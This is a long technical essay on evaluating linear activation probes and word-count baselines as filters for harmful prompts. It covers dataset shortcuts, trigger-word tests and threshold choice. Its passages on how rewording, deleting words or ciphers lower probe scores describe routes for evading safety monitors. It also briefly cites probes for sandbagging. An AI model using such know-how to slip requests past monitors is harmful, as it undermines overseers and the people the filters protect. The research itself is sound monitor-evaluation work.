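The Llama probe had the second-best score on XSTest and the worst on OR-Bench, so a probe's margin over the baseline on one dataset poorly predicts its margin on another. The baseline's AUROC fell by 0.09 from XSTest to OR-Bench, and the probes' AUROCs fell by between 0.09 and 0.24.

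The OR-Bench margins show less than they seem to, because the baseline learned its vocabulary from 450 XSTest prompts written by other authors. Its score of 0.640 measures how well XSTest's word weights carry over to OR-Bench, not how much OR-Bench's own wording reveals about the label. A word-count classifier trained on OR-Bench prompts might do considerably better, and so might a probe trained on them.

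The last column of the table uses a threshold of zero, where the probe's estimated probability of harm is one half. At that threshold the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful but are acceptable, and 0% to 3% of 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions. Testing only on Alpaca would have missed the much higher false positive rate on acceptable prompts that sound harmful. OR-Bench's labels came from a moderation step and some may be wrong, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain so many false positives.

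Tsatsos also tried choosing the threshold on XSTest, at the value that caught 90% of its unsafe prompts, but that threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. It must have been above the default of zero, since it caught fewer prompts than the default did. If he chose it using scores from prompts the probe had trained on, some of the shortfall may come from overfitting, because a probe with thousands of weights can give very confident scores to 450 training prompts and much weaker ones to new prompts. Either way, anyone who deploys such a probe should choose the threshold on prompts that resemble the real traffic and that the probe has not trained on.

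The study mainly tested whether a probe still works after developers train the model further. Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a "distilled" version trained on reasoning text written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

This happened even though the models' activations had moved. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and found that further training had rotated it by 17° to 35°. If rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only change, and the safe and unsafe activations formed two round clouds of equal size, a probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation available in the new model:

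$$\frac{d'_{\text{transferred}}}{d'_{\text{own}}} = \cos\theta,$$

where $d'$ is the distance between the average harmful and benign scores in standard deviations, and "own" refers to a probe trained on the successor itself. For the distilled models this predicts that the probe keeps 82% to 86%. The probes in fact kept 88% to 98%. A linear probe's score depends only on movement along its own weight vector, so part of the rotation may have gone in directions that the probe doesn't register.

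This stability is useful, but it isn't evidence that a probe tracks harm. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. A direction that encodes a shortcut could survive further training just as well. AUROC also didn't reflect a change that would matter to an operator. On the distilled models, the same probes ranked prompts about as well as before, but at the same threshold of zero they flagged 38% to 68% of the alarming but benign prompts.

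### If word counts match the probe, does the probe read words?

When the word-count classifier does as well as the probe, many readers conclude that the probe also relies on word counts. They are assuming that classifiers with equal scores rely on the same features.

A tie between the baseline and the probe needs checking each time. When scores are near 1.0, two classifiers can have the same accuracy or AUROC even though one misses twice as many harmful prompts as the other at a strict threshold. A tie at 0.80 on a large test set is much more informative than a tie at 0.99 on a small one.

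The second premise is not true in general. In a dataset built from AdvBench and Alpaca, nearly every harmful prompt has both a harmful purpose and alarming vocabulary, and nearly every benign prompt has neither. If purpose and vocabulary agreed in 980 of 1,000 such prompts, a classifier that detected harmful purpose perfectly and one that detected alarming vocabulary perfectly would give the same answer on all 980. They would differ only on the other 20, and a random test set of 200 prompts would contain about four of those.

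Comparing scores prompt by prompt is better than comparing totals, but similar scores don't prove that the probe and the baseline share a mechanism. Mishra and colleagues trained a TF-IDF classifier on 200 prompts and used it to rank the harmful prompts in a separate set. It tended to rank the prompts that a language model had refused above those it had answered, with an AUROC of 0.62, although it had no access to the model. The ranking agrees with the refusals because the features that lead a classifier to score a request as harmful also make models likely to refuse it. A probe and a word-count classifier can agree for the same reason, even if the probe relies on more than word counts.

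A tie between the probe and the word-count baseline still makes reliance on words a reasonable first guess. Training a probe finds whatever separates the two sets of activations, and it doesn't favour purpose over vocabulary when both predict the label. If vocabulary differs strongly between the sets, a probe that ignored it would be surprising. Changing the words and seeing how the probe responds can confirm the guess. Wang and colleagues did this with edited prompts and with XSTest, and their conclusion that probes learn surface patterns rests more on those tests than on the comparison with naive Bayes.

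On its own, a tie between the baseline and the probe shows only that the dataset can't distinguish a probe that detects harm from one that detects vocabulary, though that conclusion is often sufficient.

### If the probe beats word counts, does it read harm?

A gap shows that the probe uses something the baseline missed, which could be harm or one of several other things, such as general knowledge of word meanings. Mishra and colleagues tested for such knowledge by rewording 2,248 existing requests so that harmful ones looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. The scores below are medians over 15 models, for classifiers trained on 2,000 prompts per class. The activations came from the last token of the request.

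| Classifier | Input | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at the false alarm rate of the model's own refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | Text | 0.75 | 24% |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.794 | 33% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.811 | 35% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.809 | 32% |
| Small neural network on activations | Activations | 0.809 | 36% |

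The linear probe beat TF-IDF in 14 of the 15 models, but it did no better than the sentence-embedding classifiers, so word meanings could account for most of its advantage over TF-IDF. With word counts as the only baseline, the result would have looked like evidence that activations represent a judgment about harm.

The probe's one clear advantage was on requests wrapped in a persuasive justification, where it beat logistic regression on embeddings by 0.11, with a gain in all 15 models. That gap is better evidence that activations carry information that ordinary text classifiers miss, although it appeared only with 2,000 labels per class.

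A probe can also score higher by detecting the model's decision to refuse. Latent Guard, a published method that Mishra and colleagues re-implemented, scores a prompt by whether its activations are closer to the average harmful prompt or the average harmless one. On the reworded prompts, its median AUROC was 0.62 at the last token of the request and 0.779 at the last token before the reply. At the later position, its score also tracked each model's own behaviour. Among harmful prompts that equally many other models refused, it ranked those that this model refused above those it answered with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.59 at the earlier position. Such a score can be useful, but it is least reliable on the harmful requests that the model would answer, which a monitor most needs to catch.

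A probe can also work well on unfamiliar text and still be sensitive to particular words. For example, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to identify conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. It used training examples written by GPT-4o, after the word-count filtering described in the previous section, and tested the probes on six datasets from quite different settings, including medical notes and conversations in which a model uses software tools. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same job. The paper used those language models as its baselines, so its results don't show how the probes compare with word counts.

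Even so, one of these probes classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the team removed the word "emergency". It also missed some prompts about "responsible money laundering". These hand-picked examples show that the probe gave some words too much weight even after the filtering, but they don't show how often this happens. The probe's AUROC also overstated its value as a filter. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, against 55% for the best of the language models.

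A word-count baseline can beat a probe even when the activations hold as much information as the words. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the published form of Latent Guard scored below TF-IDF on the reworded prompts in every model. It had learned from only 200 prompts, while the baseline had learned from 4,000. With 4,000 prompts, Latent Guard's median score was still only 0.65, while a linear probe on the same activations reached 0.809. Latent Guard failed mostly because of how it combined the activations, so when a baseline beats a probe, it makes sense to try another probe before concluding anything about the model.

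### Keywords as evidence in a filter

A filter can still reasonably use keywords. Someone who wants to build a bomb will often use the word "bomb", and a filter that ignored it would throw away good evidence. But an operator needs to know whether the words are as informative in real traffic as they were in the dataset.

Word frequencies in a dataset usually differ from those in the requests a filter will receive. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and "bomb" appears in 5% of harmful requests and 0.01% of benign ones. The word is 500 times as common in harmful requests, so about one in three requests that contain it is harmful. On a military history site, the word might appear in 1% of benign requests. It would then be only five times as common in harmful requests, and about one in 200 requests that contain it would be harmful. Training on a dataset that takes its benign prompts from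 Alpaca will produce weights closer to the first case, whoever ends up using the filter.

The same reasoning applies to a whole probe. A probe might flag 1% of ordinary requests and 35% of benign requests that sound alarming, which are both within the ranges that Tsatsos measured. If 1% of a service's benign traffic sounds alarming, the probe flags 1.3% of benign requests overall, which may be tolerable if a flag only triggers a second check. If half of the benign traffic sounds alarming, as it might on a platform for security researchers, the probe flags 18%.

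Keyword evidence is also weaker when users have a reason to avoid the keywords. On the reworded prompts, TF-IDF caught 24% of the harmful requests at a false alarm rate of about 4.5%. The models' refusals, which the operator already had, caught 32% at the same false alarm rate. A word-count filter could still add something if it caught requests that the models answered, and an operator can check this by counting its correct flags on requests that the model did not refuse.

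## How dataset construction puts the label in the wording

People introduce shortcuts while assembling a dataset, usually through choices that save time or seem harmless. Anyone with the prompts and labels can look for these shortcuts in an afternoon, before training a probe.

### Auditing a dataset for cues

The first of the audit's four checks is for near-duplicates, because repeated prompts distort the counts in the other three. One computes the similarity of every pair of prompts, links each pair above a chosen threshold, and treats each linked group as one cluster. Jaccard similarity finds prompts that reuse a template, and similarity between sentence embeddings also finds paraphrases. The number of clusters shows how many different requests the dataset holds, and the largest clusters show its templates. The clusters also need to be read, because if prompt A resembles B and B resembles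 C, all three end up together even when A and C have little in common.

Another check ranks words by how much they contribute to the baseline's score. Sorting by weight alone is misleading, since a word can have a large weight and occur in only two prompts. But a linear classifier's score is a sum over words, so the gap between the average harmful score and the average benign score splits exactly into one part per word:

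$$\bar{s}_{\text{harm}}-\bar{s}_{\text{benign}}=\sum_t w_t\,(\bar{x}_{t,\text{harm}}-\bar{x}_{t,\text{benign}}),$$

where $w_t$ is the weight of term $t$ and $\bar{x}_t$ is its average TF-IDF value in each class. If twenty terms supply most of the gap, the dataset depends on a small vocabulary, and the list shows which words to worry about. If thousands of terms each contribute a little, the classes differ broadly in subject or style.

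Some entries in such a ranking will look puzzling. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) ranked words by their scores from probes for separate categories of harm, such as employment scams. Many of the top ten words in each category fitted it, but others, such as "say", "top" and "stopped", were harmless and unrelated. Such words may be noise or may reflect the prompt writers' habits, and reading the prompts that contain them will usually show which. Relevant words can also rank too low if they tend to occur together. Logistic regression divides the weight between "identity" and "theft", so each looks less important than the phrase.

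Listing the words and short phrases that occur almost only in one class also helps. The list needs a minimum count, because a rare word can occur in only one class by chance. Suppose the classes are equally large and a word unrelated to the label occurs in five prompts. The chance that all five are harmful is 1 in 32. Among 1,000 such words, about 31 would occur only in harmful prompts and another 31 only in benign ones. Requiring ten prompts cuts each figure to about one. If 90% of the prompts contain at least one listed term, a person could sort most of the dataset with the word list alone.

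Length, final punctuation and sentence form need a check of their own, because many word counters ignore them. For a feature that a prompt either has or lacks, the AUROC takes one line of arithmetic. If a share $p_h$ of harmful prompts and a share $p_b$ of benign prompts have the feature, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_h - p_b).$$

As a small example, the table compares 15 of AdvBench's harmful behaviours, printed in Zou and colleagues' paper, with the first 73 instructions in *alpaca cleaned*, a public copy of a tidied version of Alpaca. When a feature indicates a benign instruction, the AUROC is for its absence.

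| Feature | AdvBench behaviours (of 15) | Alpaca instructions (of 73) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in a full stop or question mark | 0 | 51 | 0.85 |
| Contains "how to" | 5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Contains "following" or "given" | 0 | 24 | 0.66 |
| Ends in a question mark | 0 | 12 | 0.58 |

Combining cues separates the two datasets even better. Of the 73 Alpaca instructions, 65 end in one of those marks or contain "following" or "given", and none of the AdvBench behaviours does either. Calling a prompt harmful when it has neither feature gives an AUROC of about 0.95, though the rule doesn't look for any alarming words. The samples are small, and choosing the rule after looking at the prompts inflates the score, but auditing a dataset only for words like "bomb" would still be a mistake.

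The benign prompts contain "following" and "given" because of how Alpaca stores its data. Many of its instructions refer to a text, such as a sentence to correct, that is stored in a separate field. This is true of 26 of the 73. Copying only the instruction field produces benign prompts like "Summarize the given passage" with no passage attached.

Prompt length can help predict the label even when its AUROC is close to 0.5. The 15 AdvBench behaviours have between 49 and 115 characters, while Alpaca's instructions run from 9 to more than 2,000, so very short and very long prompts are both likely to be benign. AUROC could miss this pattern because it only measures how steadily harm rises or falls with length. Sorting the prompts into length bands would reveal it. Tsatsos used the raw number of characters as a score, so the chance-level result on XSTest rules out only a steady trend.

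### Classes from different sources

Harmful and benign prompts usually come from different collections, so any feature that distinguishes the collections also predicts the label. All the pairings Wang and colleagues tested are built this way, and larger benchmarks often are too. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) gathered 27 datasets to compare jailbreak filters. Thirteen contain only attacks, twelve contain only benign prompts, and two, XSTest and ToxicChat, contain both.

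One of the filters was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, whose only input was the words and punctuation marks in each prompt. On new prompts from its training sources, it reached an AUROC of 0.99 and caught 62% of attacks. On prompts from other sources, its AUROC fell to 0.951 and it caught 40%. Unfamiliar kinds of attack may explain some of that drop, but a classifier that had learned to recognise sources would show the same pattern.

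Fomin describes two ways in which a prompt's source can reveal its label. Some traces of the source appear in only one dataset. For example, the benign prompts in that benchmark include emails from the energy company Enron, which are immediately recognizable by their layout. Other traces appear in several datasets, both harmful and benign, but still predict one label because of which datasets the researcher happened to include.

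Some prompts in WildJailbreak, one of Fomin's malicious datasets, ask the model to imagine a conversation between two bots. If no benign source contains role play, a classifier could learn to treat the word "imagine" as evidence of harm. Adding innocent role-play prompts would weaken that evidence without changing any existing prompt. The weight a classifier gives a word therefore depends on the whole mixture of datasets, and auditing each one separately will miss such cues. Fomin also found that a separate classifier could usually identify which dataset a prompt came from.

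### Prompts that a model wrote from a few examples

Writing hundreds of harmful requests by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to extend a short list. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench this way. They wrote 50 harmful behaviours themselves and generated more with Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a version of the open model Vicuna without the usual restrictions. In each round they showed it five of their behaviours, picked at random, and asked for ten new ones.

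Reaching 500 behaviours at that rate takes about 50 rounds. Each hand-written behaviour would serve as an example about five times and could influence about 50 of the new prompts. The model also adds its own patterns of wording, as the crowd workers did in the natural language inference datasets. Even the 15 behaviours printed in the paper repeat phrases. Two begin with "Develop a virus that", two begin with "Create a tutorial on how to", and two contain "step-by-step instructions for how to".

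Golchin and Wetter (2026) of the data company Labelbox measured repetition across whole safety datasets in *Intent Laundering*. They compared every prompt in a dataset with every other and called a prompt unique if no other reached a chosen similarity threshold. Since there is no agreed threshold for "very similar", they did the same with GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, cut to the size of each safety dataset for comparison.

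At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were near-identical to another prompt, and at 0.99 more than 11% still were. At 0.85, only about 11% of its prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a set of maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of its prompts had a close match, but that is still more than four times the 3.5% for its set of maths problems.

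The maths problems are a lenient standard because such collections aren't designed for variety. But they may also be a harsh one, since each word problem has its own story and numbers, while a single-sentence harmful request has less room to differ from the others. This could explain a modest gap like HarmBench's, but hardly the one between 11% and 94%.

Repetition on this scale undermines a random train-test split. If 89% of AdvBench's prompts have a close match and 80% of all prompts go into training, at least 71% or so of the AdvBench test prompts will have a close match in the training set. Both the probe and the baseline can label those prompts by recognising a template. The test set also has fewer independent examples than its size suggests, because several copies of one request count as several successes. Golchin and Wetter make the same objection to using the dataset for safety testing,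 since a model's response to one copy almost completely predicts its response to the others.

The repetition also makes the harmful class easier for a word-count classifier to detect, because a few phrases cover a large share of it. Without templates, the classifier has to learn a wider vocabulary. On toxic language, where writers can choose among many slurs and insults, the word-count baseline in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* scored 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. Comparing the baseline's scores at several training sizes is therefore useful in the audit. If 50 prompts per class are enough for a near-perfect score, the harmful prompts probably share a small set of phrases.

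### Requests that state their own bad intent

Many harmful prompts contain words that make the harm explicit. To see how common this is, Golchin and Wetter pooled AdvBench and HarmBench and listed the 40 most frequent single words, word pairs and three-word phrases. They found an unusual number of expressions with negative connotations, which they call triggering cues.

Some words in these datasets are alarming on their own, such as "steal", which also appears in longer phrases like "steal sensitive information" and "steal personal information". Others become alarming only in context. "Commit" is an ordinary word, but in these datasets it tends to precede "suicide", "insider trading" or "identity theft". A phrase can also be alarming when every word in it is neutral. For example, "without getting caught" implies that the person asking expects to do something wrong.

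An audit of single words would list "caught" without its context, so it helps to include three-word phrases. The frequent phrases also include "step-by-step guide" and "step-by-step instructions", which describe the kind of answer wanted and aren't necessarily connected with harm. Golchin and Wetter count these as cues too, because they see them as wording chosen to trigger safeguards against giving out dangerous information.

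A frequent phrase can serve as a shortcut only if it is rarer in the benign prompts, and the lists cover only harmful ones. "Getting caught" is probably rare in any set of ordinary instructions, but "step-by-step guide" may not be. The audit therefore has to compare the two classes, and how strong a cue each phrase is will depend on the benign set.

The overt wording originally served a purpose. To show that an attack could make a model comply, Zou and colleagues needed requests that the model refuses when asked directly. They also needed to be able to tell whether a response counted as compliance. A request about moving money between bank accounts would meet neither need, because a model would normally help, and rightly. If the request adds that the money is stolen, the model will probably refuse, and a helpful answer is clearly a failure. The same addition makes the prompt easy for a word-count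 classifier to classify.

Golchin and Wetter argue that the wording is also unrealistic, since even unskilled attackers rarely incriminate themselves so openly. They cite research on deception and computer security in which attackers hide their purpose behind ordinary-looking requests. Their argument is plausible for people who know that a filter will check their requests, but less clearly true of everyone else, and word lists from two benchmarks can't show how real users phrase harmful requests. In their tests, models refused far less often when such cues were absent, so the cues affect these models as well as classifiers trained on the datasets.

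### Benign prompts on other subjects

A benign set made of general instructions differs from the harmful set in topic as well as in what it asks for. AdvBench's themes include threats, misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. The first 73 instructions in *alpaca cleaned* cover primary colours, air pollution, deforestation, poems, grammar exercises and school maths. None is about committing a crime, and the closest to AdvBench's themes are a question about how Julius Caesar died, a comparison of the Cuban Missile Crisis with the Vietnam War and an instruction about data privacy.

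As a result, ordinary nouns become evidence of harm. Frequent phrases in Golchin and Wetter's lists include "credit card", "government database" and "social media post". If only the harmful prompts in a dataset mention a credit card, the baseline will give the phrase a positive weight. A customer who asks how to report a stolen card would then use several words that appeared only in the harmful training prompts.

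Subject cues are harder to spot than trigger words because each one looks harmless on its own. It helps to sort the terms that appear mostly under one label into words that suggest wrongdoing, such as "steal", and words that only name a subject, such as "database". If most of them are subject words, the label would be nearly as easy to predict after the alarming words were removed. JailbreakBench reduces the problem by pairing each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic.

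### Classes that differ in form

Two classes can also differ in the kind of sentence they contain. All 15 printed AdvBench behaviours are commands, but this is only a modest cue when Alpaca supplies the benign examples, because most of Alpaca's instructions are commands too. Seven of the nine verbs that open the AdvBench examples, including "Create", "Develop" and "Write", also open at least one of the 73 Alpaca instructions. The longer phrases that follow the verbs are more distinctive.

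Sentence form would be a much stronger cue with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Wang and colleagues used as one of their benign collections. If all the harmful prompts are commands and all the benign ones are questions, a classifier that recognises questions gets an AUROC of 1.0 without any information about harm. Wang and colleagues pair the same harmful collections with both instructions and questions, so sentence form must contribute very different amounts to their scores across pairings.

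Llorente-Saguer found a simpler cue, final punctuation, while preparing a dataset from AdvBench and Alpaca. He reports that every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and that only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts had any final punctuation. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99, in line with the formula above. He stripped final punctuation from every prompt before fitting his probes, so this cue can't explain their scores.

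The published prompts show the opposite pattern. None of the 15 AdvBench behaviours that Zou and colleagues print ends in a full stop. Of the first 73 instructions in *alpaca cleaned*, 39 end in a full stop, 12 end in a question mark, and 18 end in neither. The other four are hard to classify because the page cuts them short or breaks the line. In these examples, final punctuation predicts the benign class with an AUROC of about 0.85, which makes it a strong but far from perfect cue.

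Fifteen examples can't show how all 520 prompts end, but they contradict a claim about every prompt unless the copies differ. Some copies may have gained or lost punctuation during file conversion. Llorente-Saguer also found no final punctuation in any of XSTest's safe prompts, although most of them are questions. This suggests that at least some of his files had lost punctuation before he counted it.

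Researchers should count final characters in the exact files that will go into the model, and again after any conversion, because a dataset's description or another researcher's paper may refer to a different copy.

Many probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt. If the harmful prompts end in a full stop and the benign ones end in a word, such a probe can separate the classes by detecting punctuation. A probe that reads a later position can also pick up the difference, because the model's attention can carry that information forward.

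If harmful and harmless prompts are punctuated differently, a word-count baseline that discards punctuation can't use that difference, so part of the probe's margin over it would come from detecting full stops. A baseline that uses character sequences or surface features avoids this problem. So does counting each punctuation mark as a word, as Zizzo and colleagues did for their random forest.

Stripping final punctuation doesn't remove the difference between questions and commands. "What is the capital of France" is still recognizable as a question from its opening words. The check on sentence form therefore has to be separate from the check on punctuation.

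### Labels and filters that respond to alarming words

Wording can also determine which prompts get into the dataset and which label they receive. Researchers often sort prompts using a moderation system or a model's refusals, because reading thousands by hand is expensive. If the sorting tool responds to alarming words, it will tend to mislabel harmless prompts that contain them and harmful prompts that don't, which strengthens the link between word and label.

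StrongREJECT shows how prompt selection can tie labels to wording even when every label is right. It includes only prompts that the major providers' models refused, and Golchin and Wetter's results show that refusals depend partly on overt cues. The filter is therefore more likely to exclude a harmful request that lacks those cues than a request for the same thing that sounds harmful.

Filtering the benign side has a similar effect. Suppose a general instruction set of 10,000 prompts includes 50 that use "kill" innocently, for example about killing a computer process or weeds. A researcher who cleans the set by removing everything that a keyword filter flags will delete those 50. "Kill" then occurs only in harmful prompts, which makes it a perfect cue for the harmful label.

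The evidence that sorting tools respond to words in this way comes mostly from tests on XSTest's safe prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Labelling new prompts with such a probe would carry its errors into the new dataset. Zizzo and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt and checks whether the model refuses them. It wrongly flagged many prompts in XSTest, but also many in BoolQ, a set of ordinary yes-or-no questions, so alarming words can't be the only cause.

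None of this measures how many labels in a published harmful-request dataset are wrong because of a tool's sensitivity to words. A dataset's builder can estimate this by drawing 100 prompts that contain trigger words and having someone label them without seeing the existing labels. If that person finds 30 of them harmless and the dataset marks all 100 as harmful, the labels are tracking the trigger words. A second sample, of prompts without trigger words, would reveal harmful requests that the tool missed because they sounded polite.

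## Testing whether the probe itself relies on trigger words

To find out what a probe relies on, one has to keep the trained probe fixed, change the test prompts and measure how its scores change. A dataset audit or a word-count baseline can't show this because neither involves the probe. There are four common ways to run the test.

| Change to the test prompts | What a probe that detects harm should do | Main weakness |
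|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace trigger words in harmful prompts | Lower its score only if the edit removes the harm | The edited text can read oddly |
| Use benign prompts that contain trigger words | Keep its scores low | The prompts may also differ from the training prompts in sentence form |
| Drop every prompt that contains one of the baseline's strongest words | Rank the remaining prompts about as well as before | This also drops the benign prompts most likely to cause false alarms |
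| Match the two classes on vocabulary | Keep separating them | Matching is rarely complete, and matched prompts may be harder for other reasons |

It is worth running the word-count baseline on the same altered prompts, because its score shows how far the change really weakened the cues.

### Replacing the trigger words

In a replacement test, the probe should flag the edited request only if it is still harmful. For example, it should still flag "steal a car" after the wording changes to "take a car without the owner's permission", but not after it changes to "wash a car".

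Wang and colleagues trained probes to distinguish each of four harmful datasets from Alpaca or Dolly, using activations from three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They then asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in the harmful prompts with innocent ones, keeping the grammar and the number of words, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Finally, they ran the same probes on the harmless versions.

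For AdvBench and HarmBench, they also had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts with different phrases and sentence structures but the same harmless meaning. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes labelled benign, as a range over the three models.

| Harmful dataset | Cleaned, probe trained with Alpaca | Cleaned, probe trained with Dolly | Cleaned and reworded, probe trained with Alpaca |
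|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 20.6–26.4% | 21.4–29.2% | 82.7–99.8% |
| HarmBench | 21.0–36.5% | 25.0–30.5% | 90.5–100% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 11.0–22.0% | 19.0–37.0% | – |
| JailbreakBench | 8.0–9.0% | 13.5–18.0% | – |

A probe that detected harm would have labelled nearly all of the cleaned prompts benign. These probes labelled only 8% to 37% of them benign before the rewording and 83% to 100% after it. The choice of classifier made little difference. On one model, logistic regression and a small neural network also labelled only about 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts benign, and the neural network labelled 90.2% of the reworded ones benign.

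The percentages Wang and colleagues report must be shares of prompts labelled benign, because they describe the high figures for reworded prompts as benign content correctly identified. Their statement that a classifier that understood harm should do much worse on the cleaned prompts could mislead a careful reader, because it makes sense only if "malicious" still counts as the correct answer.

Separately, the team may have loaded JailbreakBench's 100 benign behaviours along with its 100 harmful ones and trained the probes to label all 200 malicious. The 13.5% in the JailbreakBench row can't be a share of 100 prompts, and the probes' accuracies on the original data (98.6% and 99.3%) fit a test set of 140, which is a fifth of 700 prompts (500 benign and 200 others). Such an error would help explain why JailbreakBench gave the lowest figure in every comparison.

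### What the replacement results show

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn instructional patterns (phrasing and format) as well as trigger words. The cleaning experiment, in which GPT-4o replaced the trigger words, mainly supports the part about phrasing. The probes still flagged most of the cleaned prompts, so something else must have kept the scores high, and sentence form is the obvious candidate. "How to make a bread" keeps the opening of the original prompt, and a cleaned AdvBench prompt probably still lacks the final punctuation and the references to a "given" passage that are common in Alpaca.

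The experiment gives less information about how much the trigger words mattered. The probes flagged nearly all of the original prompts, so replacing the words changed the label of roughly 8% to 37% of them. But a label changes only when the score crosses the threshold. If the threshold was 0 and a prompt's score fell from 8 to 1, the words supplied most of the score even though the label stayed the same. Comparing each prompt's score before and after cleaning would show this. So would the AUROC between the original and cleaned prompts, which would be near 1 for a probe that detects harm and 0.5 for one that responds only to sentence form.

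The replacements also made some of the text unnatural. GPT-4o had instructions to choose words that sound or look like the originals, with "bomb" to "book" and "launder money" to "lauder clothes" as examples. "Lauder" is a typing error that shares most of its letters with the trigger word, and "make a bread" isn't natural English. The harmful and benign training prompts wouldn't have contained much text like this, so a probe's score for it could be fairly arbitrary. Rewording probably removed many of these oddities, so some of the recovery to 83–100% could come from more natural text rather than a different sentence form.

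A further gap becomes clear when the results are arranged by content and wording. These are the shares that the Alpaca-trained probes flagged as harmful on AdvBench and HarmBench:

| Content | Original sentence form | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Nearly all | Not reported |
| Harmless | 63.5–79.4% | 0–17.3% |

The missing figure affects how to interpret the 83–100%. If the probes also labelled reworded harmful prompts benign, then rewording moves any prompt to the benign side, and the 83–100% is no evidence that the probes recognise harmless content. If they still flagged the reworded harmful prompts, they would be detecting harm whenever the sentence form didn't interfere. Any repeat of the experiment should include all four combinations.

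Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The original harmful prompts and their cleaned versions fell into similar clusters, while prompts from unfamiliar datasets formed separate ones. They take this as a sign that structure shapes the model's representations more than meaning does. That may be true of the largest differences between prompts, but a model could represent harm along a direction with little overall variation, which would not show up in such a plot.

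### Deleting words

Deleting trigger words is simpler than replacing them, but the results are harder to interpret because a fragment like "How to make a" is neither harmful nor harmless. *The Illusion of Intent* reports in its abstract, on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, that probe AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models after highly predictive words were removed.

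An AUROC of 0.10 means that the benign prompt scored higher in 90% of pairs. The scores still separate the classes, since reversing the sign of every score would give an AUROC of 0.90. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the average harmful score is about 1.8 standard deviations below the average benign one.

The reversed ranking is strong evidence that the probes depended on the deleted words, but it doesn't show that they used only those words. The remaining text still distinguished the classes, but the probes' weights ranked them in the wrong order. This could happen if deletion left the harmful prompts as short fragments while the benign prompts stayed mostly intact. It is hard to tell, because the abstract doesn't list the deleted words or specify whether the benign prompts lost words too. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen words would be a useful control. If that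 also ruins the ranking, the cause is broken text and not the loss of trigger words.

Probes for other behaviours also get worse when the text that gives the behaviour away is removed, but they seem to fall towards chance, not below it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* covers sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). Filtering out revealing text, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

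A cipher removes every trigger word from a prompt's text without changing its meaning. He, Sel and colleagues (*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, 2026) tried this with probes that detect conversations about biological weapons. They used five ciphers, including one that swaps neighbouring letters and one that turns each letter into a number. At first Llama-3.1-8B couldn't read the ciphers, and the probes' AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67. They then fine-tuned the model to read each cipher and left the probes unchanged. AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, close to the 0.999 that their best probe reached on plain text.

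The probes therefore don't depend on a particular spelling. But a model that has learned the cipher can recover the word "anthrax" internally, so a probe may still be responding to that word rather than to the user's intent.

### Putting trigger words in benign prompts

Benign prompts that contain trigger words test for false alarms, the error that matters most to ordinary users. Wang and colleagues ran their probes on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. The probes made almost no mistakes on benign prompts from their own training sources.

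This is better evidence for trigger words than the cleaning experiment, but sentence form could still contribute. Many of XSTest's safe prompts are short "how to" questions, and so are many harmful prompts. Missing final punctuation could also contribute, if the copy of XSTest had lost it.

Adding a copy of each safe prompt with the trigger word replaced would separate these explanations. For example, "How to kill a Python process" becomes "How to stop a Python process", which has the same form and meaning. If the probe flags 60% of the originals and 20% of the copies, the trigger words account for 40 percentage points of the false alarms, and form or subject accounts for the other 20. Reporting how many of XSTest's unsafe prompts the probe flags would also help. A probe that flags 60% of the safe prompts and 95% of the unsafe ones has learned something about harm, while one that flags 60%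 of both does not separate safe from unsafe prompts on this dataset.

A probe that does well on XSTest can still raise many false alarms on OR-Bench, as those of Tsatsos did.

Probe builders can also generate this kind of test for their own subject. He et al. combined 64 keywords related to biological weapons, such as the names of dangerous agents and toxins, with 12 innocent contexts, including crossword clues, typo corrections, translations and questions about word origins. A language model wrote one prompt for each of the 768 combinations. A second model rated how suspicious each prompt was from 1 to 5, and the team kept only the 448 with the lowest rating.

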